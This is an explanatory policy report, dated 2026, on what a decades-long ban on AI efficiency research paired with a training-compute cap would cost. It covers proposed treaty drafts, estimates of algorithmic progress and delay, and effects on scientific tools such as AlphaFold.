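# What a decades-long freeze on machine learning efficiency research would cost, and whether lower extinction risk would repay it

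## What the freeze would cover and why it is proposed

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer program acquires an ability from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Most of today's AI systems, from chatbots to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, are built this way. They have improved because companies have used far more computation to build them and because researchers have learned to get more ability out of each unit of computation. Some people fear that these two trends will soon produce superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, and that it could wipe out humanity. They want governments to limit the computation that may go into any one AI system and to ban, possibly for decades, research that would let a system reach the same ability with less computation.

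The ban on research is the more unusual measure, and its harms are harder to see. It would also restrict methods used in medicine, weather forecasting and ordinary software. Supporters accept those harms in return for protection against extinction. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on how much it would slow progress and how much extinction risk it would remove.

### Training, inference and efficiency

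Developers make a modern AI system by training it. A computer works through a very large body of text, images or other data and adjusts the system's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until its output fits the data. Smaller rounds of further training, known as post-training, then shape the result. Running the trained system to get answers is called inference. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that advocates a halt.

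A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total number of FLOP used in training measures the size of the training run. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use Nvidia's H100 AI chip as their unit of computing hardware. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they together perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

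Efficiency research is work on algorithms, training data or chips that reduces the resources an AI system needs to reach the same ability or do the same task. A better training method might halve the operations needed for the same result, and cleaner training text can also reduce them. A better chip performs the same operations with less time, electricity and money. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability, through better methods or data.

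The same efficiency gain can let a hospital run its diagnostic system more cheaply or let a frontier company build a more capable system on an unchanged budget. A ban is hard to draft mostly because nobody can tell from the method which use will follow.

### What counts as a loss

The freeze would be a legal ban on efficiency research that lasts decades. It would mostly take away things that nobody has yet. This loss is a forgone benefit, the difference between what people would have without the freeze and what they would have under it. Measuring it requires a baseline, meaning what would happen without the freeze.

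Suppose that a drug would reach patients in 2035 on the baseline and in 2041 under the freeze. The forgone benefit is six years of the drug's use. Comparing 2041 with today would miss this loss, because patients today don't have the drug either way, and counting the drug as lost for good would exaggerate it. Counting all of AI's benefits as lost would also be an exaggeration, because existing systems would keep running during a freeze and scientists would keep making discoveries without new systems.

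The baseline also has to match the policy. Proposals usually combine the research ban with a compute cap, a legal limit on the number of FLOP that may be used to train one model. Once a cap has ruled out larger training runs, the research ban adds only the loss of what better methods could have achieved under the cap. But anyone who counts only that smaller loss cannot also attribute the whole reduction in risk from both measures to the ban. It is cleaner to treat the two as one package and compare its losses and benefits with a world that has neither. That world also includes the danger from AI, which should be counted once, as the risk that the package might remove, and left out of the estimate of losses.

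### Two drafts of a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would lead to human extinction. With the book they published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose numbers they describe as best guesses. In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published an agreement by Scher and colleagues, which keeps much of the treaty's structure but puts a coalition led by the United States and China in charge. These are the two most detailed drafts of a freeze. Politicians have so far asked for less. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to outlaw superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence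 Act*, lists no ban on efficiency research.

Both drafts prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer who plans a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must report it beforehand and accept monitoring. Anyone may train freely below 10^22 FLOP. Post-training has its own limit of 10^23 FLOP, which also covers further training of models that existed before the treaty. Governments cannot recall a model whose parameters are already public, but they can forbid large modifications to it.

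The upper cap is below the 2025 frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement cites an estimate of about 30 models above 10^25. People could keep using all of these, but nobody could train a successor of the same size, so the world would in effect keep the AI it had when the freeze began. A later start would therefore leave people with better AI during the freeze. But a catastrophically dangerous model might already exist by that time, and Barnett notes that governments would then have to police inference as well as training, which is far harder.

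On research the drafts part ways.

| | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI methods | Restricts improvements to frontier methods that raise capability or "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use" | Restricts improvements to general-purpose training that would significantly raise capability towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed |
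| Approaches other than machine learning | Restricts all such research | Allows restrictions where an approach seems likely to lead to superintelligence |
| Chips | Restricts better fabrication and faster or more efficient designs | Same |
| Research on specific applications | No general permission | Permits and encourages it, naming drug discovery and climate modelling among other fields |
| Who may grant exemptions from the training cap | A 15-member council, by two-thirds vote | A technical body, subject to veto by the United States or China |
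| Duration | Unlimited | Until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous |

The wording in the left-hand column, from *Article VIII* of the treaty, amounts to a broad freeze on any improvement to frontier methods that makes developing, deploying or using AI more efficient. The treaty's definition of frontier methods includes network designs, data curation and training algorithms but excludes techniques that do not change a model's parameters, such as better prompts. The freeze would therefore restrict a new network design that halved the cost of each answer, but arguably not better software for distributing users' questions among chips. The right-hand column describes a narrow freeze, which would stop work on methods for general-purpose AI but allow application-specific research.

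Both drafts include exemptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, but these apply only to the size of training runs. Under the treaty, a hospital consortium that won permission to train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP would still have to follow the restrictions on new methods. The agreement also limits training runs above 10^22 FLOP to techniques on an approved list.

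The chip rules would affect every user of AI chips. Factories could go on making the chips, but customers would have to keep any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s in a monitored facility. The rules would also restrict research into better chips. One reason, according to Scher and colleagues, is that a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide. Under either draft, a weather service could still buy more chips, but only of the old designs.

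Each draft sets up a research division to sort restricted work into "controlled", which may continue under monitoring, and "banned". The division's officials would decide where to draw the line, so much of the freeze's eventual cost would depend on them.

### How narrow can a narrow freeze be?

The permission for drug discovery and climate modelling is hard to reconcile with the notes that Scher and colleagues attach to the same article. There they extend the ban to "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train" and to advances in inference. They also omit the qualifier "dramatically", which limits the article itself.

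The notes fit the purpose of the ban better than the article does, because small gains compound. Ten improvements of 12 per cent each multiply to a threefold gain (1.12^10 ≈ 3.1), which the authors take as the historical annual rate of algorithmic progress. A regulator who allowed every small gain would therefore allow that trend to continue.

Methods also move between fields. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, as a system for translating between languages. An official applying the narrow rule that year could reasonably have classed it as a specialised tool. A faster way of training a drug-discovery network would raise the same problem, because it might work equally well on a chatbot. So the permission clearly covers a chemist who applies existing methods to new molecules, but it is unclear whether it covers one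 who improves the methods.

Later work from MIRI has not settled which research a freeze should cover. Barnett hopes that restrictions can be limited to research that raises general capabilities. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) analyses how inspectors might enforce a ban but takes no position on what it should prohibit. The broad and narrow versions therefore need separate cost estimates, although a narrow freeze would cost nearly as much as a broad one if officials enforced it in the spirit of the notes.

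### Why ban research as well as large training runs

A compute cap alone would be simpler and would spare thousands of researchers from restrictions on their work. But Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that even a cap below the amount of compute developers commonly use does not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms keep improving what they can build within it. Scher and colleagues give three reasons for adding a research ban.

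One is steady improvement. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today will take 10^22 in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s could then train it in one week instead of two years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so after eight or nine years a single home computer could train the model in a week, if it had enough memory. A model that needs a thousand times more computation today would reach that point about six years later. Governments could respond by lowering the cap and monitoring ever smaller clusters, but they would end up inspecting people's homes, which the authors consider wrong and possibly unworkable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* also predicts that algorithmic improvements will eventually bring superintelligence within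 reach of widely accessible hardware.

That arithmetic depends on progress continuing at its past rate under a cap, and it might not, because researchers need computation to test ideas and a cap would rule out the largest tests. Scher reports that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed the capacity of fewer than eight H100s to develop, which is too little for inspectors to detect reliably. But Scher also reports that several of the most consequential innovations yield different gains at large scale than at small scale, so researchers without big machines would struggle to recognise or confirm them. A cap would probably slow efficiency research without stopping it. Barnett concludes that a restraint on AI lasting more than a few months would probably need some limits on research.

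The freeze is also proposed because efficiency can jump suddenly. According to one cited estimate, the transformer alone cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years' progress at the threefold annual rate. Governments have time to notice that their cap is failing and lower it when progress is steady, but a jump of that size might give them no warning, particularly if the discoverers kept it secret.

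The authors also worry about alternatives to deep learning, the now-dominant approach of training large neural networks. A different approach might need so much less computation that neither a compute cap nor a register of chips would catch it. This is the most speculative of the three reasons, because nobody has yet made such methods work at the frontier. It also calls for the broadest ban. The book's treaty restricts every approach to AI beyond machine learning, including any that would have turned out to be useful and harmless.

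All of this is an argument about how to prevent superintelligence. Scher and colleagues call their case for the research ban mainly descriptive, claiming that anyone who wants to prevent superintelligence for a long time must stop the research that leads to it. Readers who doubt that superintelligence would be so dangerous, or that a halt would make its eventual arrival safer, will find no reason in this argument to support the ban.

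### The costs that supporters admit

Supporters acknowledge that the ban has drawbacks. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They accept that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, give up the American lead in AI, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They hope the ban will do negligible damage outside AI, even if it has to be somewhat broad within the field. In *Why a research ban?*, a page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call the need for such a ban "very bad news".

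Critics regard the first of those concessions as decisive. Responding to the Sanders and Casar bill, ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, called banning advances in AI a profound mistake. It argued that more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Both sides agree that a halt would forgo real benefits, but they disagree about how large those benefits are compared with the danger. Scher and colleagues hold that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be reason enough to act.

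The weakest part of the supporters' account is their hope that the freeze would do negligible damage outside AI. That hope depends on a narrow reading of the ban, but their own notes tend to support the broad one.

### Why the halt might last decades

The proposed halt is long because Scher and colleagues think alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, is probably hard and that confidence in any solution will come slowly. They grant that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but it might also be too short, so they propose a long halt that leaders could end early. They list possible conditions for ending it, including a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems and firm controls on misuse. They also want governments to have time to deal with mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

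Yudkowsky and Soares also want the freeze to provide time for human enhancement. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* they say it cannot, because someone will eventually find much more efficient methods or break the ban. The best plan they can think of is to use the time to raise human intelligence through biotechnology, until researchers are able enough to get superintelligence right on the first attempt. They do not expect enhanced people to match a superintelligence, and in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* they say enhancement is no substitute for halting AI research.

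If enhancement means genetic changes to embryos, this plan would take decades. If doctors could do it safely seven years into the halt, the first children would be born in about the eighth year and turn 22 in the thirtieth, with most of their research training still ahead. Techniques that worked on adults would shorten the wait. The plan also depends on fast progress in biology, so the more a broad freeze slowed biology, the longer the halt would have to last.

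Other writers would schedule an earlier decision on whether to resume. Finke notes that most proposals plan for an end because of the benefits forgone, and recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for safe development. The length of the freeze has a large effect on the benefits lost, because the gap between the baseline and the frozen world widens with each year that methods do not improve.

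### A 30-year example

The freeze considered here runs from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2056. Every government joins and complies. No one trains a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, and efficiency research stops, including research into better AI chips. People keep using the models that existed at the end of 2026, and factories keep making chips to existing designs. In 2057 research resumes from the methods of 2026. The baseline is a world with neither the training cap nor the research ban, in which AI keeps improving.

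Assuming full compliance is unrealistic, but it keeps the calculations clear, because evasion would reduce both the losses from the freeze and the protection it offers. The example has two versions. In the broad version, a team working on drug discovery or climate models may use the AI methods of 2026 but may not make them more efficient. In the narrow version, the team may improve methods for its own application, provided that the improvements do not carry over to general-purpose AI.

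## How much AI progress would stop

The cost of the 30-year freeze depends on how fast AI would have improved without it and how much of that improvement would have come from efficiency research. Scher and colleagues use a threefold annual fall in the computation needed for training, which is at the low end of the published range. Barnett cites estimates as high as 60-fold. The estimates differ partly because researchers have measured different things. They also include some gains that a compute cap would prevent even without a ban on research.

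### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Suppose a model trained in 2024 with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and one trained in 2025 with 3 × 10^23 FLOP do equally well on the same tests. The computation needed for that result has fallen threefold in a year. A developer who still used 9 × 10^23 FLOP in 2025 would get a model that would have required 27 × 10^23 FLOP with 2024 methods. Researchers call this larger figure the developer's effective compute.

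Such pairs are rare, because companies often keep their training computation secret and tests become useless once most models score near the maximum. A 2026 review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes two ways to work with the limited data. Some researchers choose a level of ability, find the models that reached it with the least computation, and draw a trend line through them by release date. This requires few assumptions, but a line may rest on only two or three models. Others fit one statistical model to many systems at once, which uses more of the data, but they must assume how ability depends on computation and time.

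The threefold figure usually comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a fall of about 2.7-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a similar halving time of nine months for image recognition.

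The 2024 study assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI's reviewer, who worked on the study, now calls this assumption clearly false and cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The study also covers only pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text, and leaves out post-training.

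That omission has become more serious. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, explains that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's figures, describes three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude models that had almost the same pretraining loss, even though their scores on the company's combined index of ability rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140.5.

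*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores from 179 finished models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. Because the models are finished, their scores reflect some post-training. The paper's statistical method gives each AI model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and predicts the score as σ(α(C − D)). Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Because many models were tested on several of the same benchmarks, the method can rank two models that have no benchmark in common.

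With every model on one scale, researchers can estimate how much computation each level of ability took at different dates. Epoch AI's review gives the main estimate as a sixfold fall per year, with intervals ranging from 2 to 50 across model families. Two other calculations from the same study gave tenfold and twentyfold falls. The single scale also hides differences between skills. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a programming benchmark than its overall ability predicted.

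The highest estimates measure catch-up, meaning how quickly the computation needed to reproduce an ability falls after someone first reaches it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits trend lines to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each of several ability levels with the least training computation. The computation needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. Catch-up should be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can train a small model on a large one's output (distillation). Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability for 3 per cent of the training computation, not counting what was used to train the larger model.

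Critics objected to the choice of models. Two of the starting points were Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had reputedly used huge amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any successor would look efficient by comparison. But a rerun without those two models left the median at 16 and lowered the average only to 44. The spread of the results is a better reason for caution. The annual fall was about twofold at one ability level and 30,000-fold at another, and some lines had only two or three points. Overall, MIRI expected a 20-fold fall in the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

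Epoch AI's best guess, counting all training computation, is that the amount needed for the same performance falls 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. The reviewer admits that the guess might change from one day to the next. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but did far better on a well-known test of general knowledge. This simpler comparison implies slower progress, of two- to fivefold a year. The evidence therefore supports a fall of several-fold a year much better than it supports any particular number.

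Inference has also become cheaper, for several reasons. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. To remove the effect of competition on profit margins, they then looked only at models with publicly available parameters, which many firms can offer at close to cost. After dividing out the falling price of hardware, they attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms. A freeze would stop the gains from algorithms and, because it also covers chip design, most of those from hardware, but competition could still lower prices.

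### Gains that grow with scale

Most of these estimates treat an improvement as a fixed multiplier, worth as much to a university laboratory as to a frontier company. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with ablation experiments, in which researchers remove one component at a time and measure how much more computation the model needs to perform equally well. Using a small transformer, they tried older versions of several components, including the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training. Most of the newer versions saved less than half the computation.

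The savings also overlapped. The separate gains, including the gain from the transformer itself, multiply to 21.7, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues then added other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested themselves, but could still explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, whereas the 2024 study implied a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

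To look for the missing gain, they trained transformers and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the usual design for language before the transformer, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. It needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. When they extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, the factor was 352. A single figure for the transformer's advantage, such as the 7.2 that Scher and colleagues cite, can therefore be right only at a particular scale.

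The other large gain came from a change in how developers divide computation between a bigger model and more training text. A rule published in 2020 put too much computation into model size. Its 2022 replacement, known as Chinchilla scaling, increases model size and training text in equal proportion. The saving grows with the size of the training run, and was a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 scale. All the remaining improvements contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplying these two factors by the transformer's gain gives a total of about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains add up.

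Where a cap already limits training runs, a freeze may stop less progress than the headline rates would imply, because some efficiency gains appear only in larger runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each word, might improve efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25. Banning it would hardly affect a developer who could never go beyond 10^20. Gundlach and colleagues add that a cap would make such methods harder to discover.

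The size of this correction is uncertain. The proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP is about 75 times the 2023 scale in their calculation, so developers could keep nearly all the gains identified there and would lose only the extra advantage that existing and future methods offer above the cap. Davidson also thinks the correction is small when companies measure progress over short periods. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the second model with 2025 methods would take 10^26 FLOP, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold. If the company tried the new methods at the old scale, the gain might be 2.5-fold. Companies have the data to make this comparison, and Davidson asks them to publish it.

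Epoch AI notes that none of the experiments used more than about 10^18 FLOP, so the conclusions about 2023 models depend on extending curves across several orders of magnitude. A slight error in a slope would change the factor of 352 considerably, and so might better tuning of the LSTMs, which few researchers have tried to scale. The work also excludes reinforcement learning and any methods developed after 2023.

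### Better data as the main cause

Progress may instead have come mostly from better training data. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. At 10-fold a year, efficiency should have risen a million-fold between them, but their designs differ too little to make that plausible. Over the same years, developers moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, much of it generated by other models.

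In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effects of better data and better training recipes. They took a published recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

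A freeze would restrict both kinds of work, but the cause of past progress affects how much more progress it would stop than a cap alone, and how much safety it would add. Better text helps small models immediately, so researchers could keep making such gains under a cap until a freeze stopped them. If progress has come mainly from designs that need ever larger training runs, the cap alone would stop much of it.

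Patel and Han warn that their result may not hold for large models. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, but a large one has room for almost any text, and strict filtering would leave it with too little training data. Their largest runs also used 100,000 times less computation than the proposed cap would allow. However, Epoch AI points out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, an improvement that better data explains more easily than scale does. Data and scale probably both matter, and nobody has published an experiment that separates their effects near 10^24 FLOP.

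### Why the rates cannot simply continue

If efficiency tripled every year for 30 years, it would grow by a factor of 3^30, or about 2 × 10^14. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would then take 5 × 10^9, which one H100 chip could do in about five millionths of a second. Training normally takes about six operations per parameter for each word or word fragment, so a model with a billion parameters would need 6 × 10^9 operations, more than that total, for the first one alone. If efficiency grew 10-fold a year, the factor would be 10^30.

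A baseline for 2056 therefore needs a limit on total efficiency gains, and the choice of limit matters more than the choice among published rates. If threefold annual progress lasted 10 years and then stopped, the total gain would be about 59,000-fold. If progress started at threefold a year but its logarithmic growth rate halved every five years, the gain after 30 years would be about 2,400-fold. No measurement from the past decade shows which of these is closer to the truth.

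Progress may also speed up before it slows. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Scores on tests of ability did not accelerate as much, as 机器之心 notes, so the jump doesn't mean that models are improving seven times faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes an independent analysis that found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. A baseline built on the rates of 2012 to 2023 could therefore understate the progress lost in the first years of a freeze, even while it greatly overstates the loss in the last years.

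### From lost efficiency to years of delay

Measuring the loss in years avoids these enormous multipliers. Let *a* be the share of AI progress that comes from efficiency research and *D* the length of the freeze in years. During the freeze, the field advances at (1 − *a*) times its normal pace, so by the end it has made (1 − *a*) × *D* years' worth of progress and is *a* × *D* years behind the baseline.

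Estimates of the share usually start from the growth of effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the annual improvement in computation per dollar at 1.5-fold, the growth of spending on hardware at 2.5-fold and algorithmic progress at threefold, which multiply to about 11-fold. The freeze would stop better chips as well as better algorithms, so the share is (ln 3 + ln 1.5) / ln 11.25, or 0.62. Logarithms are necessary because the three factors multiply. The result changes with the assumed rate of algorithmic progress:

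| Algorithmic progress per year | Share from better methods and data | Share *a*, including better chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3-fold | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| 6-fold | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 10-fold | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Faster growth in computation would lower these shares. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the computation used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, compared with 3.75-fold (1.5 × 2.5) in the table. With fivefold growth in computation and sixfold algorithmic progress, *a* would be 0.65.

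Other evidence suggests that efficiency accounts for a much lower share of progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and attributed 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to the amount of training computation. Algorithmic progress shared across the industry was worth a factor of 7.5 over the period, while computation at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold. If efficiency accounted for only 20 per cent of progress, a 30-year freeze would put the field six years behind, or somewhat more once better chips are included.

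But that study ends with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, an exceptionally large model that relied heavily on scale. OpenAI's o3 had a worse pretraining loss than GPT-4.5 but scored higher on Anthropic's index (149 against 137), which suggests that post-training mattered more than size soon afterwards. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years and that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the algorithmic share at perhaps 60 or 80 per cent.

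These shares also miss some efficiency research. Engineers have to keep rewriting their software to keep ever larger groups of faster chips busy. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that an outsider would record the result as growth in computation, not as algorithmic progress. Patel and Han likewise argue that better model designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible. If a freeze stopped this work, some of the growth in computation would stop too.

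A share of 0.7 is a reasonable central value for recent years, though nobody has measured it directly. In the 30-year example, it gives a delay of 0.7 × 30 = 21 years. By the end of 2056, the field would have made nine years' worth of progress, reaching the baseline's level at the end of 2035. The delay would be 7 years at the end of 2036 and 14 at the end of 2046. A share of 0.6 would give a final delay of 18 years, and 0.8 would give 24.

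A 21-year delay could leave the frozen world less than 21 years' worth of progress behind. Suppose that on the baseline AI improved at its usual pace until the end of 2041 and then reached a ceiling. In 2056 the baseline world would have 15 years' worth of progress and the frozen world nine, a difference of six. The lost benefit would then come largely from the years people had spent waiting. The delay might also be temporary. Chips built during the freeze would let researchers run more experiments after 2056, so they might catch up by progressing faster than the baseline had.

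### Separating the freeze from the compute cap

The formula assumes that computation keeps growing while efficiency research stops. Under the proposed package, the cap would also stop training runs from getting larger. The table shows how the two measures combine over 30 years if *a* is 0.7 and the remaining 0.3 comes from larger training runs.

| Policy | Progress made, in years' worth | Delay in years |
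|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | 0 |
| Freeze alone | 9 | 21 |
| Cap alone, efficiency research at full pace | 21 | 9 |
| Cap alone, efficiency research at half pace | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Cap and freeze | 0 | 30 |

If efficiency research would have continued at full pace under the cap, adding the freeze delays progress by a further 21 years. If the cap would have halved that pace, the freeze adds only 10.5 years. Attributing 21 years of delay to the freeze and 19.5 to the cap counts some of the delay twice.

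A cap could slow efficiency research even without a ban, because experiments need computation. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research computation to the power 0.45. Under this formula, halving research computation would cut progress by 27 per cent, and reducing it to about a fifth would cut progress by half. The proposed cap limits each training run but not total research computation, so it might slow progress by less than either figure.

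Kaplan gives some reason to expect research to remain productive. Kaplan thinks that as AI companies get better at research, one of them might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single training run. If so, a cap alone would restrain progress less than its supporters hope, and most of the package's effect would come from the freeze. But Kaplan's figure is 100 times the cap in the two drafts, and Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP and no freeze, developers would first have to make up that 100-fold difference through greater efficiency, which would take about four years if efficiency tripled each year and two if it grew tenfold each year.

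The 30 years in the last row apply to newly trained general-purpose models, which could not advance at all. People could still get more out of existing models by using more computation on each answer and by learning to use them better. If those gains fully replaced the lost growth in training runs, the delay for users would be 21 years. The worked example uses 21 years as its central figure and 30 as its upper limit. The central figure favours the freeze, because heavier use of old models is far from certain to replace three decades of larger ones.

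### What would still improve

Most organisations take years to adopt a new technology, and during a freeze they could still adopt the AI of 2026. A hospital that started using a 2026 diagnostic model in 2040 would lose only the extra benefit of the better model it could have had without the freeze.

Users would also improve their prompts and connect models to better software tools, because neither changes a model's parameters. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) examines how much more performance people can get from a fixed model through methods such as giving it more computation for hard questions, estimating how confident it is in an answer and sending each task to the most suitable model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that using more computation when a system runs can improve its output.

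This extra computation would be expensive under a freeze. According to *The Price of Progress*, the price of running frontier models has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year as they have become larger and reasoned for longer. Without a freeze, better algorithms and chips soon make each level of ability cheaper again. In the frozen world, users would depend on factories making more chips of the old designs, and each additional answer would need about as much electricity as the last. Spending on chips also could not keep growing at its recent pace of 2.5-fold a year, which would multiply it almost a trillion-fold over 30 years.

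In either version of the example, researchers could still apply existing methods to new problems. They could train a network on newly measured proteins or a longer weather record if they stayed below the cap. The narrow freeze would also let them improve their own methods, so their specialised models might stay close to the baseline while the general-purpose models they used for reading papers and writing code fell 21 years behind.

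## Slower scientific discovery

A narrow freeze would let scientists keep improving AI methods for their own fields. That might protect science only partly, because the most successful scientific AI systems so far have borrowed heavily from research on language and images, which even a narrow freeze would stop.

### General methods in biology

AlphaFold 2, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In 2020 it entered CASP14, a blind test on structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

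Much of AlphaFold 2 relies on attention, the central operation of the transformer. For each item in a sequence, attention calculates how much information to take from every other item. The original transformer applied it to the words in a sentence to be translated, while AlphaFold 2 applies it to a protein's amino acids and the matching positions in related proteins. DeepMind also took a training exercise from the language model BERT, in which the network fills in hidden parts of its input. Using a third technique, similar to one from image recognition, the team had a trained network predict structures for about 350,000 proteins, then trained a new network on the confident predictions alongside the real data.

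DeepMind's researchers invented a good deal themselves. One of their new operations updates the network's representation of a pair of amino acids using information about a third, because the distances between three points have to be consistent. They first designed it as a replacement for attention that needed less computation. Networks with only one of the two operations were highly accurate, but networks with both were more accurate still. Efficiency research done within biology therefore improved the predictions. The narrow freeze would allow such work, but the broad freeze would not.

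AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold 2, relied less on specialised design. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, and it handles DNA, RNA and small molecules as well as proteins. According to *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2 are changing structural biology*, the part that produces the final shape dropped almost everything that people had credited for AlphaFold 2's success. DeepMind instead used a diffusion model, a type of network that became popular for generating images. Developers train it to remove noise from examples, and it can then turn pure noise into a new image step by step. AlphaFold 3 does the same with the coordinates of atoms. Some recent weather models also use diffusion.

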